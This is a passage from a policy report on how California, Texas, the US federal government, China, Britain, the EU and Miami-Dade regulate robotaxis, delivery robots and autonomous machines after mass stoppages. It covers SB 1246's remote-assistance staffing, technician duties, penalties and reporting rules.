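The definition of an immobilisation is a bigger problem because it covers only cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves them or drives them, in person or remotely. At most 63 of the 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout would count, so the long queue for remote assistance would be almost absent from the record. The state Public Utilities Commission's two-minute definition is much better for this purpose.

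This monthly duty applies to companies with a permit for driverless testing. A company applying to run a commercial service must also submit a summary of its immobilisations over the previous 12 months.

### What changes in July 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. According to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), which argues from the position of the state's cities, companies have no duty until then to send anyone to a car that has crashed or blocked a road.

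The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires the company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may be needed at once, and enough staff to respond "immediately" to every request. The staffing requirement addresses what went wrong in the blackout, when the cars had a working connection but nobody was free to answer.

The law leaves the company to work out that largest number through its own hazard analysis. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars in a blackout, 70 assistants could support only 490 cars, and the fleet needed 143 assistants. A company that plans for an ordinary evening would conclude that 70 are enough. The duty will therefore achieve little unless the DMV checks which emergency the company planned for.

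The staffing duty does not apply if a wider failure of the phone network, outside the company's control, has affected the car's connection. This exemption is fair, because extra assistants cannot help a car they cannot reach. But the duty may then lapse in an earthquake, and the law does not replace it with any requirement on how the car itself behaves.

An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. Waymo, which had 3,000 cars in February, would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio ignored how many requests the cars actually send and the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. The objection is sound, because even the blackout example needed only one person for every seven cars. Companies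 would have had to pay every day for more staff than they needed on the worst day. A requirement based on the worst case is better, provided that somebody outside the company can examine the calculation.

In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Cortese's office promised to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles, but the final law does not do this. The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States and have a licence valid in California. In its findings, the legislature calls for anyone who gives remote input to a moving car to be in the country, but the binding section covers only those who steer and brake, so Waymo can apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines.

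#### Technicians and notice

The company must send a *local incident technician* at once when a car is stuck, blocks traffic or needs on-site help, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to move or tow the car. This addresses the complaint that firefighters have to act as roadside assistance, at least when the car can wait a few minutes for a technician.

Technicians must work for the company, for a contractor that employs at least 50 of them, or through a towing firm that already has an arrangement with a public agency. Casual helpers from a delivery app, whose possible use came up at the San Francisco hearing, would probably not qualify.

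The earlier version would also have required someone to be on the scene within ten minutes. The final law instead gives the DMV until July 2028 to write guidelines on reasonable response times. The DMV must consider the size and concentration of the fleet, and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. Having enough technicians could matter more than the target time. Ten technicians who take 20 minutes per car can clear 30 cars an hour, but only if they can get through the traffic.

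Unusually, SB 1246 treats a common-cause failure as a separate kind of event. If a failure in software, communications, navigation or another shared system stops a "substantial number" of cars in one city, the company must immediately tell the city and its emergency dispatchers where the cars are and what condition they are in. It must also send technicians to any cars it cannot recover remotely.

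An outage like Wuhan's would clearly qualify, although the company might know only the last position of each car. The blackout probably would too, since the confirmation check was shared software and the overloaded help desk was a shared system. The Presidio jam is doubtful because crowds and closed roads caused most of it. The city would have needed the cars' locations just as much in that case, so it would have been simpler to require notice whenever many cars are stuck, whatever the cause.

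#### Penalties

Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the rules on technicians and notice. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

The half hour starts when someone requests a technician. The 40-minute delay that robotaxis caused an ambulance during the blackout would have counted only if someone had made that request within the first ten minutes, which was not certain because the hotline was overloaded that evening. The delay of less than three minutes when a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin would not have counted, though even a short delay can matter a great deal to a patient.

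If the higher penalty had applied to all 63 cars that people retrieved after the blackout, the total would have been $630,000. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so at an assumed $20 each it takes in that much in about half a day. The publicity and court records that penalties create are likely to matter more than the money.

#### Cars without a steering wheel

Some new robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer cannot get in and drive them away. If a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, SB 1246 requires that remote staff be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. If that fails, the company must send a technician or a tow truck.

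Releasing the brakes remotely works only while the car has a connection. After an earthquake or a network failure, the company may be unable to release them, and a firefighter beside the car may have no other way to do it. Requiring a mechanical release that works without the network would be better.

#### Quarterly records

From 2028, companies must give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times, immobilisations, obstructions, crashes and fleetwide failures. The DMV will publish a summary for each company. These records should allow the first fair comparison of how quickly operators clear the road.

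They do not have to include how often cars ask for remote help, the figure that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

### Washington and Texas

The US federal government regulates the design and safety of vehicles, while the states decide who may operate them on their roads. The main federal duty of robotaxi fleets is to report crashes, so 500 cars could stop in one night without hitting anyone and produce no crash report. California's rules keep the June 2025 reporting requirements in force within the state even if the federal agency withdraws its order.

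Federal action on blocked ambulances has so far been mostly non-binding. The federal letter of July 2026 told developers to fix the problem but set no new standard. In September the Department of Transportation published AV 5.0, a national strategy for automated vehicles. It creates no binding duties but announces a first step towards performance standards for automated driving, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

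H.R. 10033, a bill Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August, would go further by requiring standard guides for emergency workers and a 24-hour hotline. It would also give the federal regulator two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars support emergency work. Congress is unlikely to act on the bill this session, but its provisions could be added to a later transport bill.

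Police forces have already described the problem that every company's cars work differently. A standard guide would help with this, but neither the guide nor the hotline would prevent a mass stop.

Texas used to require very little of robotaxi companies, but a 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and lets the state suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. A vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, but this requirement alone does not prevent it from stopping in front of an ambulance. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new rules require licences and emergency response plans, and links them to robotaxis that blocked emergency crews. The legislature passed the law before the Austin shooting of March 2026, so that incident cannot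 have prompted it.

A plan for emergency workers would have been useful in Austin, where the officer did know how to move the car. Its value depends on whether every officer who might need it has read it.

### China after the Wuhan outage

China first responded to the outage by stopping new robotaxi permits. The freeze lasted several months and affected companies whose cars had kept running. Permits were available again by 23 July 2026, according to San Vicente.

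A freeze on permits keeps fleets from growing, but does nothing about a car that already has a permit and loses its connection. Including Baidu's competitors in the freeze was defensible for a few weeks, since their cars might have had the same weakness and the authorities needed time to check. The end of the freeze is harder to judge because Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage six weeks later. The authorities may have had a private explanation, but outsiders cannot tell whether permits resumed because the fault was fixed.

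A longer-lasting response is a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, which in July was still a draft and not yet binding. It would require the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff. The drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June, according to ifeng's review of the outage.

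This rule most closely matches what seems to have happened in Wuhan. Its effect will depend on what counts as reasonable, since a car that stops in the fast lane is also following a strategy of its own. The standard therefore needs tests in which a car loses its link on an elevated road and has to get off it. Cars that each pass such a test alone could still fail when 100 of them need the same hard shoulder at once.

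China's transport ministry also issued a trial guideline in December 2023 that calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. California considered the same ratio and dropped it. That ratio might well have helped in the San Francisco blackout, but remote staff can't help cars that have lost contact with them, whatever the ratio.

### Britain's two licences

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it still needs detailed regulations. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026.

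The Act separates two responsibilities that California mostly gives to one permit holder. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board, including detecting and responding to problems. The same company may do both jobs. The separation suits fleets because a blackout can overwhelm an operator even if its cars drive well. It may also make it harder for firms to avoid responsibility when one supplies the software and another runs the control room.

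The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But it is a standard for driving, and gives little guidance on how many taxis may lose the same server at once. Limits on simultaneous stoppages and requirements for fleet drills would fit naturally in the operator's licence.

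### Sweepers and waste robots

Laws about automated vehicles may not cover a machine that sweeps a square at walking pace, because it may not count as a car. Even California's detailed rules leave some doubt about large street sweepers, because their category of heavy driverless commercial vehicles covers those used mainly to carry goods.

The European Union regulates many such machines through product law. Its new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that work and travel in an autonomous mode, but not road vehicles that need type approval under EU vehicle law. Whether a sweeper is machinery or a road vehicle can depend on how its maker built it.

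Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a *supervisory function* that sends a remote supervisor information from the machine and an alert when something dangerous is happening or about to happen. The supervisor can use it to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but not for ordinary remote driving. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or through cameras.

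The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise. If forty waste robots each raised an alert in the same minute, they could overload a supervisor, as robotaxis overloaded Waymo's assistants.

The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Under a strict reading, a network failure would therefore stop all 40 robots wherever they were, even in crossings or in front of fire stations. The requirement is a sensible precaution for one machine on a building site, but for a fleet in a town it is nearly the opposite of what China's draft requires. Technical standards could resolve the conflict by letting a machine that loses its supervisor finish a short, slow trip to a safe place.

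The rule would also make some swarms less decentralized. If waste robots coordinate only through tags at street corners, their maker would have to add a link from every robot to a supervisor. The town could then stop the swarm, but the link would add a shared service that could fail.

### Robots on the pavement

Cities regulate delivery robots very differently. In 2017 San Francisco limited tests to three robots per company and nine in the whole city, and required a person to walk near each one. A cap that low rules out most fleet failures, but also any commercial service. Toronto banned delivery robots from its pavements in 2021, largely because of the risk to disabled people.

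Miami-Dade County in Florida has been considering an ordinance that would limit delivery robots to 8 mph on pavements and 6 mph in busy pedestrian areas, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. Robots would have to give way to pedestrians and could stand idle on a pavement for no more than 30 minutes. Operators could face fines of up to $500. Commissioners were due to take the final vote on 17 November 2026.

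The 8 mph speed limit is high. At that speed, a 50 kg robot has about 320 joules of kinetic energy, almost six times as much as at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. At 6 mph it has about 180 joules. If the aim is to protect pedestrians, the lower limit of 6 mph would be a better rule for the whole county.

The proposal would also keep robots out of crosswalks, wheelchair ramps and school zones while school speed limits apply. WLRN's short report does not make clear whether that time limit applies to all three places or only to school zones. A robot permanently banned from crosswalks could not cross most streets, so the county presumably means to stop robots from lingering in them or to keep them out at certain times.

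The part about ramps addresses a failure that has already happened. In 2019, a Starship robot blocked a ramp that Emily Ackerman needed. The traffic lights were about to change, so a 30-minute limit on idling would not have helped her. A rule that a stopped robot must leave enough width for a wheelchair would be more useful.

Micky Steinberg, the commissioner behind the proposal, wants a report after one year because the industry changes so fast. To be very useful, that report would need a count of blocked pavements and the hours the robots worked. Without both, the county would rely on complaints, whose number depends on how many people know where to send them.

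### Who should decide?

Robotaxi companies generally prefer state or national rules to a different set in each city, and they have some good reasons. A taxi trip can cross three city boundaries in 20 minutes, and every car in the fleet runs the same software. If one city required cars to pull over when they lost their connection and the next required them to stop where they were, engineers would have to write and test both behaviours. A mistake in switching between them could affect every car that crossed the boundary. A city could also use safety rules to protect its taxi drivers from competition.

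Texas has accepted this argument since 2017, when it barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress in early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case and limit what states may demand of a vehicle's driving performance. That trade could be reasonable if the federal regulator read the safety cases and had standards to judge them by. It has only announced that it will start work on such standards, so removing the states' powers now would leave a gap in oversight.

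Cities answer that they deal with the consequences. In California, state agencies issue the permits, but a robotaxi stopped across the road blocks the local fire service. City officials also know which park has only two exits and which street the fire engines use. SB 1246 lets cities sue and receive the penalties, but it doesn't let them refuse a company or limit its fleet. Britain's permit scheme gives local authorities more influence, because taxi-like services need the local licensing authority's consent.

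Reason Foundation argued that California should see how the 2024 law and the DMV's new rules worked before adding more. The legislature partly accepted this by delaying SB 1246 until 2028. Because of the delay, companies will still have no legal duty to send anyone to a stranded car during the July 2027 fireworks.

Responsibility for closure messages seems sensibly divided between the state and local officials. The state sets one format and one deadline, so a company needs only one system for all of California. The local official decides which streets to close and for how long, because state legislators cannot know where a fire will break out. Big planned events could be handled the same way, with a statewide procedure for temporarily limiting the number of cars and a city official who sets the limit for each park or stadium.
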